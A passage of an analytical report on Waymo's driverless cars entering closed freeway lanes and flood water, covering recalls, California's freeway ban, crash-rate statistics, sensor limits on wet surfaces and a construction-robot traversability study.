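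The three cars near Burlingame on 5 November and the three cars on 9 November were probably involved in two separate events, rather than one event with a wrong date. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, dated the Burlingame entries to the day before the traffic break. Waymo's account of the 9 November entries depends on their coming after its change of 6 November. If the events were separate, the Burlingame cars would be among the first eight. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo's list includes lanes closed by patrol vehicles, so the car at the traffic break may also be one of the eight.

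### California's restriction and Waymo's reply

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, and it announced the decision on 17 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones where there were workers, vehicles and equipment. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) also quotes Groveman as referring to "similar incidents" on 18 May, the date of the seven Bay Area entries in the June filing. The DMV stressed that the November incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action.

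Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets, but said it would continue freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. News reports present this wider pause as a response to California's order. According to Tiền Phong's summary of the filing, Waymo had already begun adding restrictions on 10 November, the day before the order, and all the affected cars had an interim remedy by 11 November.

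In its public reply, Waymo said the US 101 encounters "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents". The first statement is consistent with the filings. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven autumn entries, and Transport Topics found none in the spring. But 24 entries are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, 24 independent entries would have about an 8% chance of producing none. These entries were not independent, because several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, so the record is even weaker evidence of safety. The DMV based its case on the presence of workers in those lanes and did not need a collision to act.

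Waymo's word "isolated" is harder to defend, because within seven months cars with the same family of software entered freeway closures in two states. On four separate days, at least three of them did so. Waymo may have meant that such entries are rare among all its freeway trips, but that is a different claim, and its filings contain no figures to check it.

The order also requires Waymo to satisfy the California DMV that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they return to freeways in the state. As far as the June filing shows, Waymo had previously decided for itself when to return. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* had already added data-reporting requirements and new means of enforcement. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving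 safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the freeway restriction "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and welcomed it.

### A second freeway recall

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Each covered 4,488 cars, Waymo's entire driverless fleet according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Its permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA published the filing on 24 November, so Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

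The other recall concerned people who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped correctly when an officer at an intersection signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that once the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo traced the collision to software that did not reliably retain a command while the person who gave it was out of view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

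The software interpreted the officer's signal correctly at first, then behaved as if the order had lapsed when the officer disappeared from view. The same failure could happen at roadworks if a truck passes between a car and a flag worker. Waymo's recall over school buses involved similar behaviour, with cars stopping for a bus with flashing lights, then setting off again before the lights had gone out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

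### Did the June repair work?

The autumn entries show that the June repair did not eliminate the problem. Every driverless car had the new software by the end of June, and Waymo has not suggested that any car missed the update. Waymo listed thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but these totals are a poor measure of the repair's effect. The June filing includes an unspecified number of "other events", and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. By autumn it had more cars and was offering freeway rides in an additional city. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period.

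It is also unclear whether the repair worked over the summer. Waymo's November list starts on 1 October, more than three months after its cars began to return. Waymo may have had nothing earlier to list, in which case the repair may have worked until the cars encountered new layouts or received a faulty update. Or Waymo may simply have started its review from that date.

The comparison is also harder because the June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covered the sixth, which has different sensors. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, links both generations to the first eight autumn entries but does not say how many involved each. If most of the cars were sixth-generation, the entries would be weaker evidence against the repair on fifth-generation cars.

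The wording of the two filings suggests that recognition was the main problem remaining after the June repair. Wilkins quotes the November defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of the other freeway hazards that were prominent in June. Tiền Phong adds that the cars could still continue at high speed after entering. The June software should have slowed any car that detected a possible construction zone, so cars that continued at speed probably hadn't detected one, and the changes to priorities and speed would not have taken effect. This reading is tentative because it depends on a short quotation and a second-hand summary.

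The operational measures have a worse record. Waymo introduced some in April, but seven cars entered closed lanes in May. It narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November, but three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These measures keep cars away from closures the company knows about, so the cars may have entered closures that it did not know about or that its restrictions did not cover. The pause in all markets avoids this problem by keeping cars off freeways entirely.

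### What the filings leave out

Waymo did not include camera images, lidar data or lists of detected objects in the June filing. It also left out the cars' speeds, the name of the freeway, the time of day and the software version. Without this information, nobody outside the company can sort the 24 entries by kind of failure.

Federal investigators can ask a company for more information than a recall form requires. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that it had opened an investigation into how the cars behaved around stopped school buses and would look for other similar incidents. Waymo recalled the software a week later. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 into whether that repair had failed, because most of the violations the agency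 knew of had happened after the update. The article also mentions federal investigations into a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, but none into the freeway closures. The school-bus inquiry is a close precedent for a freeway investigation, since it also concerns behaviour that continued after a software repair.

Waymo's filings cannot be used to rank it against Tesla or Amazon's Zoox. Waymo was the first robotaxi company to offer rides on freeways, so its cars have had more time to encounter freeway closures. A company that keeps its driverless cars on city streets will have no freeway entries to report, regardless of how its software would perform there. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* notes that NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, but does not link that investigation to work zones.

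## What fleet statistics can say about rare hazards

Waymo's filings list its cars' entries into closed lanes but not the closures the cars passed correctly, so they don't give a failure rate. Studies of crashes per mile driven show that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they are far less informative about any single rare hazard.

### How driverless and human crash rates compare

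The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They chose Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage data.

At the time, US companies had to report almost any contact involving their self-driving cars to NHTSA, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the three researchers read the companies' written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, leaving aside the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car. Of 736 incidents across all companies, 159 met this standard or might have, and 64 of those involved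 Waymo cars without a human driver.

The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, and the human drivers 222 billion. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the humans' 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

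Judging written accounts is subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. The accounts also omit details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the accounts from every company and found that about 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the text never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by checking a separate airbag field. Driverless cars are also sometimes empty, so they carry nobody who can be hurt, and Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent gap in injury severity between driverless and human crashes.

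Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles as of June 2026. It reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its analysts weight the human figures towards the streets where its cars drive most, and add an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

These choices greatly affect the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who included Oakland and other surrounding areas and made no such allowance, got 1.27. Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower figure. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also suggest that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational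 Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

### What an average hides

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over every situation it meets. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of the miles and has a crash rate of rᵢ, the overall rate is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ. Rare situations have tiny weights. If 0.1% of a fleet's miles run past closed lanes, those miles could have ten times the average crash rate and still account for only about 1% of all crashes.

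Crashes involving one rare hazard could change Waymo's overall injury-crash rate very little. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 182 crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with about 1,023 at the human benchmark rate. If ten more crashes had injured road workers, Waymo's rate would rise to 0.71, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

With more mileage, researchers can measure the rate of a rare type of crash more precisely, provided they count it separately. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. With five times the mileage, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers. Neither comparison has a category for work zones. Both also exclude freeways, so the 24 freeway entries would not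 have affected the results even if a car had hit someone.

### One in 29,000

When Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, it said its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", according to SFist. The thirteen entries in its June filing fell within the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. At 10,000 times a day, the cars would have driven through construction zones about 380,000 times, or roughly 29,000 times for each entry.

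This is not a failure rate, because all thirteen entries were on freeways, but Waymo did not limit the 10,000 daily passages to freeways or to zones with a closed lane. A few cones around a manhole on a side street may count as much as a closed freeway. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of freeway closures the cars met, which Waymo has not published. The table shows what the thirteen entries would mean under different assumptions about that number.

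| Assumed share of passages at freeway closures | Passages in 38 days | Disclosed entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 380,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 10% | 38,000 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1% | 3,800 | 1 in 290 |
| 0.1% | 380 | 1 in 29 |

The count of thirteen excludes the unspecified "other events" in the filing that NHTSA published, as well as any entries into closed lanes on city streets. Both omissions make the failure rate look lower than it was. The choice of dates makes it look higher, because the period starts and ends with a failure.

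The thirteen disclosed entries sound negligible when expressed as "one in 29,000", but not when measured by distance. Waymo has said its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, which makes about 22 million miles in 38 days and one disclosed entry every 1.7 million miles. That is 0.6 per million miles, close to the rate at which its cars are in injury crashes.

### Why thirteen entries are not thirteen trials

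If the entries had been independent and equally likely on any of the 38 days, the chance of all thirteen falling on three dates would be less than one in a billion. Even if Waymo's freeway restrictions that spring had left only ten days of normal driving, the chance would be about one in 50,000.

Shared software is the likely explanation. Robotaxis run copies of one program, so their responses to a confusing gap in a row of cones are not independent the way human drivers' judgements are.

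Engineers knew long before robotaxis that software failures can cluster. Salako and Zhao explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that a program tends to fail on particular groups of similar inputs, and that its surroundings can keep supplying those inputs for a while. A self-driving car may therefore make several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. An early error can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely.

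Clustering makes any estimate less certain. With thirteen independent events, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about half to 1.7 times the observed rate. If the entries came from only three independent occasions, the interval for the rate of occasions runs from a fifth to almost three times the observed rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet passes n closures without a single entry. If each passage has the same probability p of failure and the passages are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with that record, set the chance to 5%:

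(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If a fleet encountered 3,000 closures and entered none, the upper bound would be about one entry per 1,000 closures. A single entry would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need nearly 60% more closures to reach the same bound.

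Correlation between outcomes reduces the effective number of trials. If m cars pass each closure and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, n passages provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten cars at each closure and a correlation of 1, all ten always do the same thing, so 3,000 clean passages count as only 300 trials, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 1,580 trials, and the bound is roughly one in 530.

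Salako and Zhao found that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence in the software after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. A long run without failures can mean either that the software is reliable or that conditions have been easy, and a few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. Salako and Zhao also found cases where assuming independent outcomes does no harm, so correlation between outcomes does not automatically invalidate a safety claim.

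Software updates can also change p, which the rule assumes is constant. An update that fixes one layout can introduce an error on another, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero after each update. Suppose 100 of Waymo's 10,000 daily passages are at freeway closures. Collecting 3,000 error-free passages there would take 30 days if they were independent, but 300 days if groups of ten cars always behaved alike. Waymo finished its June repair on the 29th and filed another recall on 19 November, 143 days later, which is less than half of those 300 days.

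Assessors can carry over some evidence from an older software version if they have good grounds to believe that the change was an improvement, using methods cited in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The November entries weaken those grounds for freeway closures. Waymo pools all its software versions in its crash comparison, arguing that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but it cannot show whether the current version handles closures.

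Salako and Muhammad warn about records that lack detail. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log would show only four failures, without distinguishing the two kinds. They prove that an assessor using the coarser log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with assumptions meant to be cautious. A work-zone count that combines needless stops with entries into closed lanes would have the same weakness.

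### What crash reports leave out

Both crash-rate comparisons rely on reports that companies file under a federal order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. Companies must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. They include less serious crashes in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

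A car that drives between two cones, passes a crew at speed and leaves by the next exit has not crashed under this definition, however close it came to the workers. If the car clips and breaks a barrier, the company has to file a report. Fresh concrete is a borderline case, because the wheels damage property but a company could dispute that sinking into a slab is an "impact".

NHTSA declined to add near misses to its reporting order because collecting them would increase the burden on companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, and also draws on complaints and news reports. Companies must report safety defects even when nobody has crashed, which is how the freeway entries became public. The order can therefore serve its purpose well enough but still be a poor basis for measuring how often cars enter work zones.

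No national rule requires companies to report mileage either, and crash counts are hard to interpret without it. Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes on California's public dashboard for 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Most of that share may reflect the size of its fleet. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while its crash rate per mile fell.

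### Should overall safety decide?

Responding to the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), argued that regulators should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of driving and avoid "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he adds that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

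Waymo makes a related argument against delay. It cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On this view, a regulator who suspends a safer fleet over a rare fault would cause more injuries, because its passengers would go back to human drivers.

California's DMV based its freeway order on cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. Average safety can improve while the risk to a small group gets worse, and road workers bear this risk even if they never ride in a robotaxi. Unlike one careless driver's mistake, a software error may also be repeated by every car with the same software until engineers find a fix. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo agrees that its crash figures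 do not settle what is safe enough, and it leaves that question to its checks before release.

Setting a separate limit for each hazard makes it more likely that a fleet will fail one by chance. A fleet tested against human drivers on twenty hazards at the usual 5% level will fail about one by chance, even if it is no worse than they are on any of them. Human drivers also enter work zones, so a limit of zero entries could ban a fleet that would make road workers safer. But chance is a poor explanation for the freeway entries, which continued after a repair meant to stop them.

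The two arguments conflict less than they seem to in the case of California's order. Potter notes that Waymo has cited its 95% and 82% reductions in earlier disputes, but those figures cover surface streets, where the state still lets its cars drive. They are not evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers on freeways, so the freeway ban does not give up any measured safety benefit.

NHTSA is developing performance tests and standards for driverless cars' behaviour after incidents in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency crews, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*. A numerical limit on how often the cars enter closed lanes would require counting the closures each fleet passes and every entry, with or without a collision. To compare that rate with human driving, regulators would also need to know how often people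 enter closed lanes, which none of the crash-rate studies measures.

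## Telling wet concrete, mud and flood water from drivable road

Counts of closures and entries can show how often a failure happens, but not why. For wet concrete, mud and flood water, part of the cause is physical. All three lie where the road should be, can be nearly flat, and produce readings in most of a car's sensors similar to those from a wet road.

### How wet surfaces appear to each sensor

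Dry asphalt scatters light in every direction. When a film of water covers it, some of that light reflects off the water's surface back down to the asphalt and is absorbed, so the road looks darker. The water's surface also acts as a weak mirror for light from above, which makes the road look glossier.

Water reflects much more light at shallow angles. According to the Fresnel equations, for a camera 1.5 metres above the road, still water reflects about 4% of the light at a point two metres ahead, 40% at 10 metres and 73% at 30 metres. From a distance, the camera therefore records mostly reflections of sky and buildings in a puddle, and very little light from the bottom that could reveal the depth.

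Lidar needs a rough surface to scatter some of each laser pulse back to the car. Still water reflects most of the pulse away from the car, so a puddle often shows up as a gap in the point cloud. Some pulses bounce off the water, hit a wall or another car and return the same way. The software calculates each point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places a false point below the road. Fresh concrete and mud usually return points, but these lie flat, like points from a road.

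Car radar has a wavelength of about four millimetres and barely penetrates water, so it cannot measure the water's depth. A puddle and a smooth slab both reflect most of the radar signal away from the car.

A thermal camera, a less common sensor, offers extra clues by recording the heat that a surface gives off. Evaporation cools a wet road, and a fresh slab can look cool beside sun-warmed asphalt, but so can a patch of shade. Cement releases heat as it hardens, though mostly some hours after pouring, so an hour-old slab may not look warm yet.

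A polarising camera measures the direction in which light waves vibrate. Reflections from water are fully polarised at about 53 degrees from the vertical, or two metres ahead of the car at the same camera height. Polarisation falls to about 26% at 10 metres and 9% at 30 metres, so the signal is weakest at the longer distances where a moving car most needs it. It also shows only that a surface is wet and smooth, which is true of both a rain-soaked road and freshly poured concrete.

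| Surface | Camera | Lidar | Possible clue to whether a car can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet asphalt | Dark and glossy | Flat, with weaker returns | Lane markings continue, and other cars cross with light spray |
| Standing water | Reflections of sky and buildings | Gaps or false points below the road | How far the water reaches up kerbs and tyres |
| Fresh concrete | Even grey, shiny where water has risen to the top | Flat | Boards along the edge, tool marks, no lane markings |
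| Mud | Brown and uneven | Nearly flat, with weaker returns | Ruts and footprints |

### Why the surroundings may reveal more than the surface

Cameras, lidar and radar record the top of a surface, but whether it can hold a car depends on its strength. Fresh concrete starts to flow under a pressure of roughly one kilopascal, and a car tyre presses on the ground with more than 200 kilopascals. A week later the concrete can carry a car, but rain may give it the same dark sheen it had when fresh.

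Wet concrete is easier to recognise from its surroundings than from its surface. Workers pour it between forms, which are boards that hold it in shape until it sets. A mixer truck, workers with trowels and a row of cones or barriers are usually nearby. Most of these stand upright, so a camera can pick them out from much farther away than the slab itself. If the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a slab five metres long that starts 50 metres ahead fills only about five rows of the image, while a mixer truck four metres tall at the same distance fills about 160.

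The cones and flag workers on Golden Gate Avenue gave the Cruise car this kind of context, but it can also mislead. A mixer truck may be driving over sound road on its way to another job, and a crew may go home and leave a slab to harden behind a few cones. Evidence from the surface itself still matters in those cases, particularly when someone has moved a cone. Software that combines the two kinds of evidence could treat an even grey patch that matches the road's colour as suspect if it has boards along its edge and lies behind cones.

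### A construction robot whose camera can overrule its lidar

The closest published experiment concerns a small robot that drives around building sites. *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* (Karnekar, Mandhane and Ramkumar, 2026; AMRs are autonomous mobile robots) starts from two opposite errors in the robot's lidar map. The lidar software fits flat planes to the ground, so it marks wet mud and "ponding concrete" as clear. It also marks speed bumps and slopes as obstacles, although the robot can drive over them.

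The three engineers, from the Indian company FloMobility, recorded more than 1.75 hours of driving at two active sites. A program picked out images that differed from one another. Software then proposed an outline for each object and surface, and people corrected the outlines. This produced 506 images labelled with 28 classes. The engineers used 415 images for training, all from the first site, and 91 for validation.

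The "ponding concrete" class used by Karnekar and colleagues may differ from the freshly poured concrete that trapped the Cruise car. In building work, ponding often means keeping a slab under shallow water while it hardens, and such a slab may already be firm. Karnekar and colleagues describe the class only as a flat hazard that cannot bear a load.

The system assigns each image pixel a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then projects the lidar points into the image and gives each point the label of the pixel it lands on. It sorts the points into a map of 200 by 200 cells, each 10 centimetres wide, with the robot in the middle, and uses fixed rules to mark each cell as clear or an obstacle.

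| Camera label and confidence | Lidar reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wet mud or ponding concrete, above 0.60 | Clear or obstacle | Obstacle |
| Wet mud or ponding concrete, 0.60 or below | Clear or obstacle | Same as lidar |
| Puddle, at any confidence | Clear or obstacle | Same as lidar |
| One of 20 other hazards, such as debris or rebar, above 0.80 | Clear | Obstacle |
| Flat road, above 0.40 | Obstacle | Clear |
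| Terrain or rocky terrain, above 0.50 | Obstacle | Clear |
| Anything else, including sky | Clear or obstacle | Same as lidar |

Suppose lidar reads a cell as clear and the camera labels it ponding concrete with a confidence of 0.55. The threshold is 0.60, so the system keeps the lidar reading and the robot may drive over the cell. If the confidence rises to 0.65, the system marks the cell as an obstacle. A slightly different view of the same patch could be enough to cause this change, even if the ground stays the same.

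The rule also considers only the most likely label. If the network gives a cell 0.55 for ponding concrete and 0.35 for wet mud, 90% of its confidence is on surfaces the robot should avoid, but the rule still marks the cell as clear because neither score passes 0.60. Adding the two scores before applying the threshold would fix this case.

The thresholds also favour movement. The camera can remove a lidar obstacle with a confidence just above 0.40, but it needs more than 0.60 or 0.80 to add one. That may suit a slow robot that would otherwise stop at every speed bump. On a street, the same rule could remove a real barrier that the network had mistaken for road with low confidence.

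Fixed rules let an engineer trace any wrong cell to the label, confidence or lidar reading that produced it, but they treat each cell separately. They mark the cells occupied by a worker or machine as impassable, and this has no effect on the grey patch beside them unless the network used the surrounding scene to label that patch.

### What the robot experiment found

Karnekar and colleagues scored the labels by intersection over union, calculated on pixels rather than boxes. The network averaged 0.579 over all classes. It scored 0.953 on sky and 0.816 on flat road, but only 0.188 on wet mud, which was rare in the training images. If the network had marked the right number of pixels as mud, that score would mean that less than a third of them were actually mud. The paper gives no separate score for ponding concrete.

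Karnekar and colleagues argue that the low score comes mostly from blurred edges, and that the rule needs only a few confident cells in the middle of a patch. This is partly convincing, because a robot can avoid a mud patch without knowing its exact outline. But for blurred edges alone to explain the score, the network would have to miss a border about 28 pixels deep on every side of a square patch 100 pixels wide. It may well have missed some patches altogether.

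To test the combined system, the three engineers hand-picked cases from their recordings, mainly ones in which lidar was wrong. The system was right in all 46 cases at the first site and in 40 of 51 at the second, which was not in the network's training data. Only a small share of the cases involved the hazards most relevant to this section.

| Surface | Training site | Unseen site |
|---|---|---|
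| Wet mud | 3 of 3 correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| Ponding concrete | 2 of 2 correct | No cases |
| Large puddle | No cases | 1 of 1 correct |
| Rocky terrain that the camera called debris | No cases | 0 of 11 correct |

Because both sites were real, the experiment shows that a camera can correct this lidar error, but it gives almost no information about how reliably. Even if the two correct results on ponding concrete were independent and typical, the true failure rate could be up to 78%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. For the four mud cases at the unseen site, the limit is 53%.

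The single puddle was correctly treated as an obstacle, but only by accident. Lidar classified it as clear, while the camera misclassified it as debris with enough confidence to make it an obstacle. If the camera had correctly identified it as a puddle, the robot would have driven in, because the rule for puddles relies on lidar to judge their depth.

The reverse happened in the eleven failures, where lidar correctly identified rocky ground as clear but the camera classified it as debris with high confidence, so the system blocked a usable path. Karnekar and colleagues have not yet tested the system in dust, glare or low light, nor have they let it steer the robot through a full run.

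### From a robot's map to a car's stopping distance

The robot's map covers 20 by 20 metres, so it reaches only 10 metres ahead, which is more than enough at walking pace. A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The figures below assume a half-second delay and a grip of 0.7 on dry road and 0.4 on wet road.

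| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Walking pace (1.5 metres a second) | 0.9 m | 1.0 m |
| 25 mph | 15 m | 22 m |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 50 m |

If a car's map reaches only 10 metres ahead, the car would have to stay below about 20 mph on a dry road and 16 mph on a wet one to stop before a hazard at the edge of the map. At 40 mph in the rain, it would need to recognise a slab of wet concrete from 50 metres away.

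Making the map bigger does not solve the problem, because the sensors capture less detail at greater distances. For the camera described earlier, one row of pixels covers about 3 centimetres of road at 10 metres and 83 centimetres at 50. Lidar points also spread out, and the robot's software fills the gaps between them by copying nearby labels. One point labelled as flat road with high confidence is enough to fill an empty cell up to four cells away. That is a reasonable guess on a dry site, but standing water also leaves gaps, so the software could label the edge of a flood as road.

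### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, detected flood water but drove on at reduced speed. The current swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

Waymo said in its recall filing, published by NHTSA, that its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. By this description, the defect is in how the car decides to respond to the water, rather than in detecting it. When software cannot rule out deep water, the safe choice is to stop before reaching it or turn round.

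Waymo reported the defect only for "higher speed" roads. One possible reason is that the planner gave too much weight to the risk of stopping there, where drivers behind may not expect it. This is a guess, because Waymo left the cause blank in its filing.

The filing's chronology begins with the San Antonio car on 20 April, but GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that another Waymo was caught in high water elsewhere in the city about two weeks earlier. If the earlier car behaved the same way, Waymo had a warning before it lost a vehicle. GovTech calls it a separate incident and does not describe what the software detected.

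Four days after the car was swept away, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Ferrell (2026) wrote in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* that the company was pulling the cars from city streets, but the filing describes only the restriction on faster roads. Waymo applied that restriction through its maps and weather controls on the day of the incident. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not address what a car would do if it encountered deep water anyway.

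### Later floods and the missing final remedy

A month later, on 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. Every affected car had the interim remedy by then. An empty Waymo drove into water on North Avenue and stalled, and videos showed the water close to its headlights. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in a second car. She told WSB-TV that it got out of one pool and hit another a few minutes later (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026). Before the second, she said, it "didn't appear to be slowing down as much as I would have expected". Waymo sent a human driver to take her home.

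Knudsen's account suggests a somewhat different failure from the one in San Antonio, because a car that barely slows may not have detected the water or may have judged it shallow. Neither would be the defect in the recall, though it is unclear from the reports whether these streets counted as higher-speed roads. In any case, weather restrictions had not kept the cars out of flood water. Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, in some cases because of forecasts rather than incidents.

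Before returning to San Antonio in September, Waymo adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and updated its software to detect flood water better and change route, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The rerouting is what addresses the San Antonio failure, because that car had already detected the water. In October the company opened the service to everyone in the city, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

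Neither outlet describes the update as the final remedy for the recall. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists that remedy as still under development, and Waymo does not seem to have published one since. The September software may in practice be the remedy, but without an amended filing, outsiders cannot check which failure it was meant to correct.

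On 18 November, a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on central San Francisco, and several Waymos stopped. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. Two lanes were flooded, and the car blocked one of the few that traffic could still use. It either treated a passable lane as impassable or could not find a way round, which was the opposite error to the one in San Antonio.

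The mayor counted at least five immobilised cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). A passenger in one of them waited through half an hour of failed attempts before company staff remotely moved the car to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Neither report distinguishes cars that stopped deliberately, following their rules, from cars that stalled and may have been disabled by water.

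The incidents fit the explanation that Waymo's updates made the cars more cautious, but they don't prove it. They took place in different cities and in different depths of water, and San Francisco had also seen stalled Waymos during a power cut in 2025. The incidents do show the risks of each error. A car that drives on through flood water can be lost and anyone inside endangered, while one that stops can block a street that ambulances need.

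Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The suspension avoided both errors. A forecast can justify such a pause for a flood, but there are no forecasts of where crews will pour concrete, even though the crews know in advance.

### Judging depth and grip

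Both errors would be rarer if cars could tell how deep the water is. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV that self-driving cars, like people, struggle to estimate puddle depth precisely.

In *Safety4DM*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how well models detect water with how well they judge its depth. They collected 6,000 photographs of normal, flooded, snowy and obstructed roads. Annotators graded each flood as under 15 centimetres, 15 to 30, or over 30 at its deepest point. The researchers then trained three vision-language models of different sizes on four-fifths of the photographs and tested them on the rest.

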